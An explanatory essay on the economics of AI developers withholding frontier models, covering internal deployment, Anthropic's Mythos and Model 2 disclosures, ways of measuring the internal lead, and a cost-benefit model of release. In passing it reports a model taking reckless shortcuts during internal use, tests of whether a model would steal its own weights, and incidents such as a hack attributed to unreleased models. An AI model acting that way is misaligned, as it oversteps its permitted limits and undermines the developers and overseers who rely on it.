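# Why AI Developers Keep Their Strongest Models Internal

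## What it means to keep a model internal

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the general-purpose AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and earn money by letting other people use them. A developer's best model is often not for sale. According to AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), each of the models behind those products spends months inside its company before the public gets it. Staff can use it in the meantime. Some models later go on general release, which means that any paying customer or member of the public can use them. Others are available only to a few selected outsiders, or to nobody outside the company.

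*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that by late 2026 people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. The concern in that debate is safety, but developers also have commercial reasons to hold a model back, and strong commercial reasons to sell it.

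Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model for real work, whether or not outsiders also have access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, uses a narrower definition that covers only systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops that restriction and includes any model that does the developer's AI research, engineering, data generation, testing or infrastructure upkeep, even if customers can buy the same model. The broader definition suits a study of incentives better because it separates the decision whether to use a model in-house from the decision whether to let anyone else use it. Withholding concerns the second decision and means delaying or declining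 the general release of a model that is already in internal use.

### From training to release

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this is usually done. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, engineers make the base model usable by training it on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer then builds the model into a product, with a chat window,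 web access and filters.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's training and tests, describes how staff got access before then. Engineers save snapshots, or copies of the model's weights, during training. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests run during training showed it was ready. Mythos Preview looked strong enough that Anthropic added a check. It kept the first usable snapshot away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, the team replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic released an early version for widespread internal use on February 24.

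Anthropic began using the model for real work six weeks before the announcement, in a version that was still in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which the model carries out a long task with tools and little supervision.

This use was also a trial, and it turned up a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In the worst ones, the model took reckless shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. The company adjusted the training several times in response. Some in-house use before launch is therefore ordinary product development and needs no strategic explanation.

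Anthropic has since added a waiting period before it may use a new model to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research.

The work left before a general release is mostly testing the final version and building safeguards against misuse. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Staff can work with a model for months before the safeguards are good enough for public release.

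### Four outcomes

In the mildest case, the developer only delays the release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and reported spending that time on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement. With a delay like this, the firm loses some months of sales but releases a better product.

In a limited release, selected outsiders get access through vetting, invitation, contract or a very high price. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work, rather than putting it on general sale.

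A developer can also release a smaller or more restricted version of a model and keep the full one back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic also sells a code-scanning product, Claude Security, that runs on Mythos 5.1, so business customers can benefit from a model they may not have direct access to. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers may come to prefer selling what they build with their best models to selling the models themselves.

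Finally, a developer may never release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily and that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell.

Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart while they are happening. A model six weeks into internal use looks the same from outside whether it will launch in a month or never, and a company with no plans to release a model today may decide to release it later. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small and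 the answers are forecasts, but they show that permanent withholding is a mainstream expectation among people in the field.

### What it costs to run a model

A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time the trained model is run to produce outputs. The inference bill grows with the number of users and the length of the work, and models that reason at length before answering need more computing power per question.

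Developers measure inference in tokens, the chunks of text, often a short word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. They sell it through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes pricing per token as the industry standard. Claude Fable 5, for instance, launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch. At those rates, a customer pays $25 for a job in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000.

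Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. A developer can use it to make a cheap product from an expensive model, and a rival who buys access to that model can try to do the same.

### Weights can be shared, chips cannot

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, as with a recipe. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats trained weights as non-rival because the developer can copy them to any number of machines without retraining. But each running copy needs chips, and a chip serving a customer cannot run a research experiment at the same time.

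The value of using a model in-house is not by itself a reason to withhold it, because a firm can release a model and still use it internally. Suppose internal use is worth $5 billion a year to a firm and sales would bring in $3 billion. Releasing the model would give the firm $8 billion minus the cost of release, so withholding it is more profitable only if that cost is above $3 billion. The threshold would be the same if internal use were worth $50 billion. More generally, if A is the value of internal use, R the gain from release and C the cost of release, keeping the model internal yields A and releasing it yields A + R − C. Withholding is therefore better only when C is greater than R, whatever the value of A.

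Arguments about withheld models often overlook that a firm can use a model internally while also selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the competitive advantage from automating scarce expertise inside the firm as too valuable to forgo. That may be true, but a firm that sells its model does not have to forgo this advantage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives two incentives for exclusive internal use: automating the work of the firm's own researchers and keeping the technology from rivals. Only the second is a reason for exclusivity. Automation is a reason to use the model heavily, but a firm can do that while customers use it too, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a think-tank report, lists internal use as one of four markets for AI companies, alongside sales to businesses, consumers and governments, and nothing about model weights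 prevents a firm from serving all four.

The size of A matters indirectly because it can raise C. The more useful a model is to its developer's researchers, the more the developer loses with each chip it uses to serve customers, and the more a rival could gain by buying access to the model.

The most general cost of releasing a model is the chips needed to run it for customers. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the hard problem for the big cloud companies is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use they give up when they assign computing power to one customer or project. Chips carry this cost because they would not otherwise sit idle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and still judged that the industry was buying too little computing power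 to meet demand. But a developer can raise its price or cap usage until demand fits the chips it is willing to spare, so scarcity explains a small or expensive release more easily than it explains a decision not to release at all.

A release helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research and distil it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to withhold their large base models, partly for fear of distillation, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them.

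Safeguards cost money, take time, and make the product worse for some honest customers. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests. Safeguards can also delay a launch. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

Releasing a model can also cause harm. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic gave its cyber abilities as the main reason for keeping it off general sale. C includes only the harm that release adds, and some risks exist without release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model can damage its developer's own systems or corrupt the training of its successor even if the firm has no customers.

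On the other side of the account, R is more than this year's sales. The researchers interviewed also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities, and both make a strong model hard to sit on. The incentives on each side are these:

- For withholding: more chips for the firm's own research; no help to rivals, whether as users or through distillation; no need to build and run safeguards for the public; no harm by outside users, and no blame for it.
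- For release: revenue; investors who want to see growth; customers who would otherwise settle with a competitor; prestige.

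## How far internal models have run ahead of released ones

The internal lead is the gap, in months or in capability, between a developer's best internal model and its best generally released one. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a handful of cases since 2023, and the public record for most of them consists of only a few dates and a sentence or two about plans.

### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

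OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Three months later it launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, although its staff already had GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about seven months after training ended, which is slightly longer than the six months it reported. Some members of the public had unknowingly used the model before then. Microsoft revealed on launch day that Bing's chatbot, which it had opened to testers five weeks earlier, had been running on GPT-4 all along.

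In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The model worked under the contestants' time limits and without internet access. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released in August, was a different model, and that it did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. OpenAI disclosed this lead while it still had it, whereas outsiders learned how long the gap had been with GPT-4 only after that model's release. But the announcement covered only mathematics, and OpenAI did not indicate how the olympiad model compared with GPT-5 at writing code or anything else that customers pay for.

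The dates are better documented for Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for either of these. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats the six weeks of internal use that began on February 24, 2026 as normal practice. Only selected partners got access at first, so ordinary customers waited longer. On May 28, the company said its safeguards had improved enough to offer models of that level to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, fifteen weeks after staff started using the early Mythos Preview.

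Those fifteen weeks overstate the lead somewhat, because the model changed during that time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from the much stronger one that partners received in April. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. Some people who judged Mythos Preview unremarkable had been looking at results for the early version. The size of an internal lead therefore depends on which version one measures, and the first version that staff use may be much weaker than the one that eventually ships.

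### Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026), which assessed the dangers from the company's models, disclosed Model 2, the in-house model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. The comparison also applies to Fable 5, which anyone could buy, because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

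Anthropic said Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6, its previous flagship, to Mythos Preview. Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others. As a precaution, Anthropic gave it to parts of the company with tighter controls before allowing wider use. An unreleased model is not necessarily a stronger one, as the report's second unreleased system, Model 1, shows. It was broadly level with the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even in-house.

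Two sets of scores measure the difference. One comes from CoBench, an internal Anthropic test of 449 real problems from the company's own research and development, according to 吕 (2026), *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document by the AI blogger thezvi.

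The other set comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. 吕 puts Model 2 about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, credits the individual index values in the table to an internet user called prinz, and these values are consistent with the 1.5-point difference.

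| Model | Who could use it | CoBench | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic and selected partners | 54.8% | 158.91 |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted users; anyone, as Fable 5 | 50.3% | 161.29 |
| Model 2 | Anthropic only | 62.8% | 162.79 |

On CoBench, Model 2 solved roughly 56 more of the 449 problems than Mythos 5, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to produce. If each problem is an independent trial, the standard error on the difference between two such scores is a little over three percentage points, and Model 2's lead is nearly four times that. The 4.5-point drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could be noise.

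Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its research staff outright would score at least 85%. Model 2 covers a bit more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5 to that mark. (新智元 gives 85% as the score of Anthropic's human researchers, but thezvi and 吕 both describe it as the bar for full replacement.)

Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably from the test, so Model 2's score of 62.8% presumably understates the share of Anthropic's debugging it can handle. The filter also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because it removes that model's surest successes and keeps its failures, which may explain some of Model 2's eight-point lead over it. The comparison with Mythos 5 is safer, though any model with strengths similar to Mythos Preview's would also lose some easy points.

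Anthropic described Model 2 to Axios only as an exploratory version. thezvi suggests that the company may be keeping it internal because it is specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or too helpful to competitors. The scores fit the first explanation best. If Model 2 is much better at Anthropic's own work but barely better at everything else, customers who can already buy Fable 5 would pay little extra for it. Anthropic would then gain little from releasing it, and even the routine cost of testing and safeguarding another product could outweigh that gain. This is an inference from two numbers, and Anthropic has not confirmed it, but it does show that a firm can keep its best model internal without any grand strategic motive.

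### The mathematics models of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked every step. Mills reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

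Anthropic began selling a new top model eleven days before the proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits that model with solving two problems in the physics of black holes and with writing a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Customers therefore already had access to a model that was very strong at mathematics. But turning a known proof into code differs from finding one that no one had found in more than 150 years, and it is natural to read the Riemann result as a sign that internal models were far ahead of released ones.

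It is hard to say how large the gap between the internal and released models is, because there is no control in which the same mathematician worked on the same problem with Fable 5.2, given the same time and computing power. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and a research version may differ from the product in how long it can run as well as in how well it reasons. The proof shows what an unreleased model could do with expert help, but not whether the released one would have failed.

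It is even harder to tell how far OpenAI's model is ahead of released ones. Its hundreds of solutions are impressive, but the count depends on which problems the company chose to attempt and how much computing power it used. Neither firm has published general test scores for its mathematics model alongside those of its best product, whereas Anthropic did so for Model 2.

### Three ways to measure the lead

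The simplest measure is the time between the day staff start using a model and the day customers can. It needs only dates, so it works for any company and does not depend on the choice of test. The gap was about seven months for GPT-4, counting from the end of training, and fifteen weeks for the step from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.

This method doesn't work for Model 2, because a model that never goes on sale has no release date. Its lead can instead be measured up to the date when Anthropic first released a model as good. The *Risk Report* covered events up to July 15, so staff had Model 2 by then. Anthropic's next top models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1. Model 2's lead lasted about seven weeks or more if they matched it, and nearly four months if Anthropic only caught up with the 5.2 models on November 9. The published comparisons don't show which release caught up.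 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) calls their cyber abilities the strongest "of any model we have released", which leaves Model 2 out of the comparison.

Index points measure capability directly. In Epoch AI's original index, each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score on that benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

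where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to many models and many benchmarks at once puts them all on one scale, even when no two models have taken exactly the same tests. Since the best models have climbed this scale fairly steadily, one can also turn points into months. On that basis thezvi puts Model 2's 1.5 points at about one month of progress.

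The index is also least reliable for the strongest models, which score close to 100% on the older benchmarks. The formula's curve flattens near the top, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimate of ability. At 95%, a given rise in ability moves the score only about a fifth as much as it does at 50%. 吕 notes that Anthropic had limited data for Model 2 and that the error range around its 1.5 points was wide. One month is a rough central guess, and the data may be compatible with no general lead or with a lead of several months.

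The last measure is performance on the firm's own work, and it is the most useful of the three for studying incentives. A developer gains from an internal model according to how well it does that developer's work, not how it scores on public exams in law or chemistry. CoBench is an attempt to measure this, but nobody outside Anthropic can run it, and other companies have different problems. It also tests only the ability to find the cause of a fault, while researchers must also decide what is worth trying.

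Model 2's lead is perhaps a month on the index and large on CoBench, though nobody outside the developer can date the period in which it was ahead. The CoBench lead can't be converted into months, because that requires knowing how fast scores normally rise from one model to the next, and the CoBench score fell between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The index rose by more than two points between the same models. Since the two measures rank those models in opposite orders, it is unsurprising that they also give different pictures of Model 2's lead.

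thezvi trusts the index least here, and guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 the general skills that a product needs. On that view Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. The CoBench result lends this some support. The other part of the argument is weaker: it leans on Anthropic's choice to compare Model 2 with the enormous jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic brought up that jump to say that Model 2's was smaller, and a step can be smaller than a huge one and still be of almost any size.

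### What outsiders get to see

Every case so far became public because a company chose to disclose it, its own policy required a report, or something leaked or went wrong. Model 2 became public through a required report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, commits it to regular risk reports, and Model 2 was in use when one came due. A model that staff began using on July 16 would have fallen outside the period the report covered.

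The policy has not always led to prompt disclosure. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the rules then in force required the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of some internal deployments. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after giving it to staff. It is debatable whether the rule applied to that deployment, but even on the company's own terms, outsiders can expect to hear about an internal model weeks after staff start using it.

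Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 while preparing to sell shares to the public, and 吕 reads the report as a message to investors that the company still held a leading position. A firm may mention an impressive internal model to look strong, or keep quiet about it to avoid alarming regulators or tipping off competitors. These motives distort the public record in opposite directions, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger at any given time. Accidents are a less selective source of evidence. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Such incidents show that a model exists and can do damage, but they reveal little about how far ahead of released models it is.

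Independent checks have been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. It tested Anthropic's reasoning about risk but took no new measurements of Model 2. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

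The developers' own tests are also becoming less useful. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The companies' disclosures are also too different to show how the gap has changed over time. OpenAI has given a date for one model and an olympiad score for another, while Anthropic has given percentages on a private test. Nobody has published scores for several firms' best internal and best released models on the same tests at regular intervals. Even then, including exploratory versions could be misleading. Such a version may excel at the tasks its developers tried but be too unreliable, slow or expensive to sell, in which case its best result overstates how far ahead of the market the company's next product will be.

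### Is the lead widening?

The disclosed leads have not grown in calendar time. GPT-4's seven-month lead in 2022 and 2023 is still longer than the fifteen weeks from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. Anthropic's lead in capability was probably smaller in July 2026 than in March, when staff had Mythos Preview and customers were still using Opus models. thezvi notes that the Mythos jump was several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index. Model 2's jump was worth about one month.

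If progress speeds up, a lead of the same length in time amounts to a larger lead in capability. Anthropic judged in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. At double speed, a six-week lead would contain as much progress as a twelve-week lead did before. This is a good reason to expect the capability gap to grow, but it does not show that it has grown.

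The best evidence that the gap is widening comes from November, when Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. In August, Anthropic had called Model 2 only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If both descriptions are accurate, the gap grew considerably in about four months. The Riemann proof partly supports the sources' account. But they gave no scores, and many of them were arguing that the models were too dangerous to release, which is easier to argue about a very powerful model.

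Where each date falls in the release cycle affects any comparison of the gap at two dates. A developer's internal lead tends to grow while a new model is in training and internal use, and to shrink the day that model goes on sale. A snapshot taken just before a launch will therefore show a larger gap than one taken just after, even if nothing has changed over the long run. Both 2026 snapshots came soon after a launch. July 15 was five weeks after Fable 5, and the Riemann proof in November came eleven days after Fable 5.2. The November case is more striking because Anthropic's internal lead should have been small so soon after a launch. That one case is enough to take the possibility of a widening lead seriously, but establishing it would take comparable scores from several release cycles.

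## Selling access compared with using the model in-house

Withholding a model beats releasing it only when the cost of release, C, exceeds the gain, R. Each of these has several parts, and writing them out gives the value of a general release:

V = M + S − O − G − F

- M is the sales margin: what customers pay, minus the cost of serving them, including the price of the chips.
- S is the strategic benefit of having customers, beyond the money they pay. It includes easier fundraising and keeping those customers away from competitors.
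- O is the opportunity cost of the chips: the profit they would have earned in the firm's own best use, again after paying for the chips.
- G is the future profit the firm loses because rivals use the model or learn from it. This can be much smaller than what the rivals gain, since some of their gains may come in markets where the firm does not compete.
- F is the cost of safeguards, including sales lost when filters block honest customers and the cost to the firm of any harm the filters miss.

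M and S make up R, while O, G and F make up C. The firm should release the model if V is positive. Deducting the price of the chips from both M and O avoids the easy mistake of counting them twice, as an expense and as a lost opportunity, because the price then cancels out of M − O.

### Dividing the chips

A firm can sell some of its chip time and keep the rest for its own research. Both uses have diminishing returns. The first hours sold go to the customers who will pay most, and later hours to those who will pay less. Researchers likewise start with the most promising work. If the last hour sold earns $5 and the last hour kept earns $8, the firm gains $3 by moving an hour from customers to research. It should keep moving hours until the last hour in each use earns the same amount.

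A chip shortage alone justifies selling no access only if the firm's least valuable hour of in-house chip time is worth more to it than the best-paying customer would pay for that hour. This condition is hard to meet, because a firm that keeps every chip will end up using some of them on work it barely needs.

Much of G and much of F arise with the first customers. A rival can start learning from a model with a single account, and the firm has to build its filters whether it expects a thousand users or ten million. So M and O mainly determine how much to sell, while G and F, minus S, can determine whether to sell at all. A firm that sells nothing is therefore more likely to be worried about rivals or misuse than short of chips.

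### A worked example

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a former scientist at a leading AI company who guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. On that estimate, a developer would get $10 worth of research work from each dollar of computing it used in-house.

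The return from selling access depends on the gross margin, g, the share of revenue left after paying for the chips. For simplicity, this assumes that chips are the only cost of serving customers. A dollar of chip time brings in 1/(1 − g) dollars, which is $2 at a 50% margin and $4 at 75%. Selling access matches the return from in-house use only at a 90% margin. Taken at face value, the estimate strongly favors keeping every chip for in-house use.

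But the tenfold return can't hold for every dollar the firm spends. Suppose it holds for the last dollar when the firm uses 10% of its chips for AI research work, and that the return then falls as the share grows:

return on the last dollar = 10 × (share ÷ 10%)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly returns diminish. If b is 1, doubling in-house use halves the return on the last dollar. If b is 0.5, doubling cuts it by 29%, and if b is 2, by 75%. Suppose also that the margin on sales stays the same however much the firm sells. The firm should keep chips until the return on the last dollar falls to what customers pay, which gives these shares:

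| How fast in-house returns fall | Kept at 50% margin | Kept at 75% margin | Kept at 90% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly (b = 0.5) | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| Moderately (b = 1) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Quickly (b = 2) | 22% | 16% | 10% |

The firm sells nothing in only one of the nine cases. In that case, the last dollar still returns $3.16 when the firm uses all its chips itself, while customers would pay $2. The firm would start selling if the margin rose above 68%. When b is 1, the last dollar returns only $1 at full in-house use, so any positive margin makes some sales worthwhile.

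The remaining terms can still reverse the decision. Suppose a firm has $10 billion of computing a year and b equals 1. At a 75% margin, it sells three-quarters of its chip time for $30 billion and gives up in-house work worth about $14 billion, so M − O is about $16 billion. At a 50% margin, it sells half for $10 billion and gives up about $7 billion, so M − O is about $3 billion. If rivals and safeguards cost the firm $5 billion more than the strategic benefits are worth, V is about $11 billion in the first case and about −$2 billion in the second. At the 50% margin, the firm should therefore withhold the model, even though M − O is positive.

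The tenfold figure is one person's guess, made in 2025 about models that could do AI research. It also measures salary rather than profit, and a firm saves $1,000,000 only if it would otherwise have hired the people. Models doing research need chips for their experiments as well as to run themselves, and the $100,000 may not cover both. But research that produces a better model could be worth far more than the wages it replaces. The example is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting what any company will do.

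### The case for entering other industries

A developer could also use its own model for work other than AI research. In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, Abramovitch (2026) predicts that AI companies will keep models in-house and use them to make money in other industries, through partnerships or by building companies within their own.

The argument starts from the premise that M is hard to raise. Customers can switch suppliers easily, and open-source competitors can distil the best models and catch up in 6 to 12 months, so a developer has little time to recover its rising training costs. Abramovitch expects investors to fund losses for only about one more round. The developer could then earn more by using its model directly than by selling access, for instance in quantitative trading, where firms use statistical methods to decide what to buy and sell. Abramovitch puts that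 industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, and notes that many people at AI companies used to work in it.

Trading also gives a firm a reason to keep a model to itself. An edge, or an insight that lets a trader profit from mispriced assets, loses value as more firms act on it. Abramovitch assumes that its total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm alone would make E, n firms would make E/n together and E/n² each. With two firms, each would earn a quarter of E. A developer that sold the edge to ten firms would collect only a tenth of E, even if it captured all their profits from it.

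Even if that assumption is right, it is an argument for exclusivity, which a developer can also get by selling to a single trading firm. That firm might make more from the edge than the developer could, and so be able to pay well for it. Withholding the model also keeps the edge scarce only if competitors don't sell models that can find it. And the reasoning doesn't apply to most industries. A hospital that uses AI to schedule its operating theatres better, for example, loses little when another hospital does the same.

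### Arrow on selling knowledge

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), gives a more general reason to use knowledge rather than sell it. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. A buyer can also reproduce it at little or no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information themselves. But Arrow adds that the owner may not gain much this way, because they "may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others".

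Selling access to an AI model avoids most of these difficulties. Customers can try the model on their own work for a few dollars before committing to it. They get answers rather than weights, so they have no copy of the model to resell and must pay again for the next answer. Each answer also takes computing power to produce, whereas Arrow was concerned with information that costs very little to pass on. The main exception is distillation, in which a buyer trains another model on the answers and can reproduce part of the original model's ability.

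Arrow's argument applies much better to a model's discoveries than to access to the model. Suppose a developer's model finds a pattern in share prices. The developer can't easily prove to a fund that the pattern works without revealing it, and patents offer little protection, so trading on the pattern may be the best way to profit. A promising drug molecule is easier to sell, because a patent lets the developer show it to a drug company and still own the rights. The difficulty of selling knowledge is a better reason for a developer to run its own trading business than its own drug company.

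### Teece on what the inventor lacks

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of a 1986 paper, is mainly about Arrow's doubt that the owner of an invention can exploit it well. An invention usually makes money only when combined with complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service, which the inventor may not have.

EMI, a British music and electronics company, developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and Technicare could already provide both, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI lost its market lead within six years and was out of the business by the eighth. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention,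 the failure of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

Teece's advice to inventors depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on what kind of assets it needs. Generic assets do not have to be tailored to the invention. When an asset is specialised, either it depends on the invention or the invention depends on it. When an asset is cospecialised, each depends on the other. If copying is difficult and many suppliers offer the assets the inventor lacks, the inventor should contract with them. If copying is easy and a critical asset is specialised, the inventor should try to own it, because otherwise its owner may take most of the profit. Owning every asset is usually unnecessary and far too expensive. Teece notes that no company could keep up with all the technologies in a personal computer alone.

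In drug discovery, the assets an AI developer lacks include laboratories, clinical trials, experience with regulators and a sales force. Many drug companies have these, which favours selling them access to the model. If rivals can match the model in 6 to 12 months, Teece's reasoning favours owning the assets instead, but building a drug company takes far longer. Teece also warns that there is no point in building a specialised asset if imitators can do it faster and more cheaply. A developer in a hurry would have to buy a drug company or find a partner.

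Teece's framework fits AI poorly in one important respect, because it deals with one innovation at a time, while a general-purpose model has uses in hundreds of industries that each need different assets. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) uses patent data to compare language models with the research of many companies, and finds that the models suit a large and technologically varied group of companies. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications that could use such models. Patents miss much of the economy, including most trading strategies, but the finding still implies that a developer that kept its model off the market to protect a trading business would lose sales in every other industry. The developer could avoid much of that loss by selling the model under a contract that forbids its use in trading, much as Anthropic limited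 partners to cybersecurity work with Mythos Preview.

The framework also treats the complementary assets as separate from the invention. A CAT scanner could not train its own operators, but a strong AI model can supply some of the skills needed to make money from it, such as programming, financial analysis and writing advertisements. The better the model is at these tasks, the less its developer depends on customers' expertise.

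### Expertise, data and customers

A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that AI companies have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they know far less about every other field than about AI. This is the simplest reply to the case for in-house ventures, but better models could weaken it by supplying the missing expertise. Private data, licences and distribution are harder to replace. However capable its model is, a developer still needs permission to manage other people's money and has to persuade doctors to prescribe a drug.

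Finance offers some evidence on both sides. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reports that progress in mathematics has made it plausible that language models can help with quantitative research. But success in systematic trading still depends on data, infrastructure and capital, according to Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*. According to *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI startup Thinking Machines reported that an open model with additional training had beaten leading commercial models at financial analysis. If adapting a model to the task matters more than having the best general model, a developer gains less in finance from a stronger internal model than it might seem.

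Duprey (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the fund Situational Awareness, which spends about $18 million a year on Claude, lost 65% in one quarter. The fund had bet heavily on the AI buildout, and one quarter's result is weak evidence about the quality of the model's advice. But the loss shows that buying a lot of access to a strong model is not enough to make a fund profitable.

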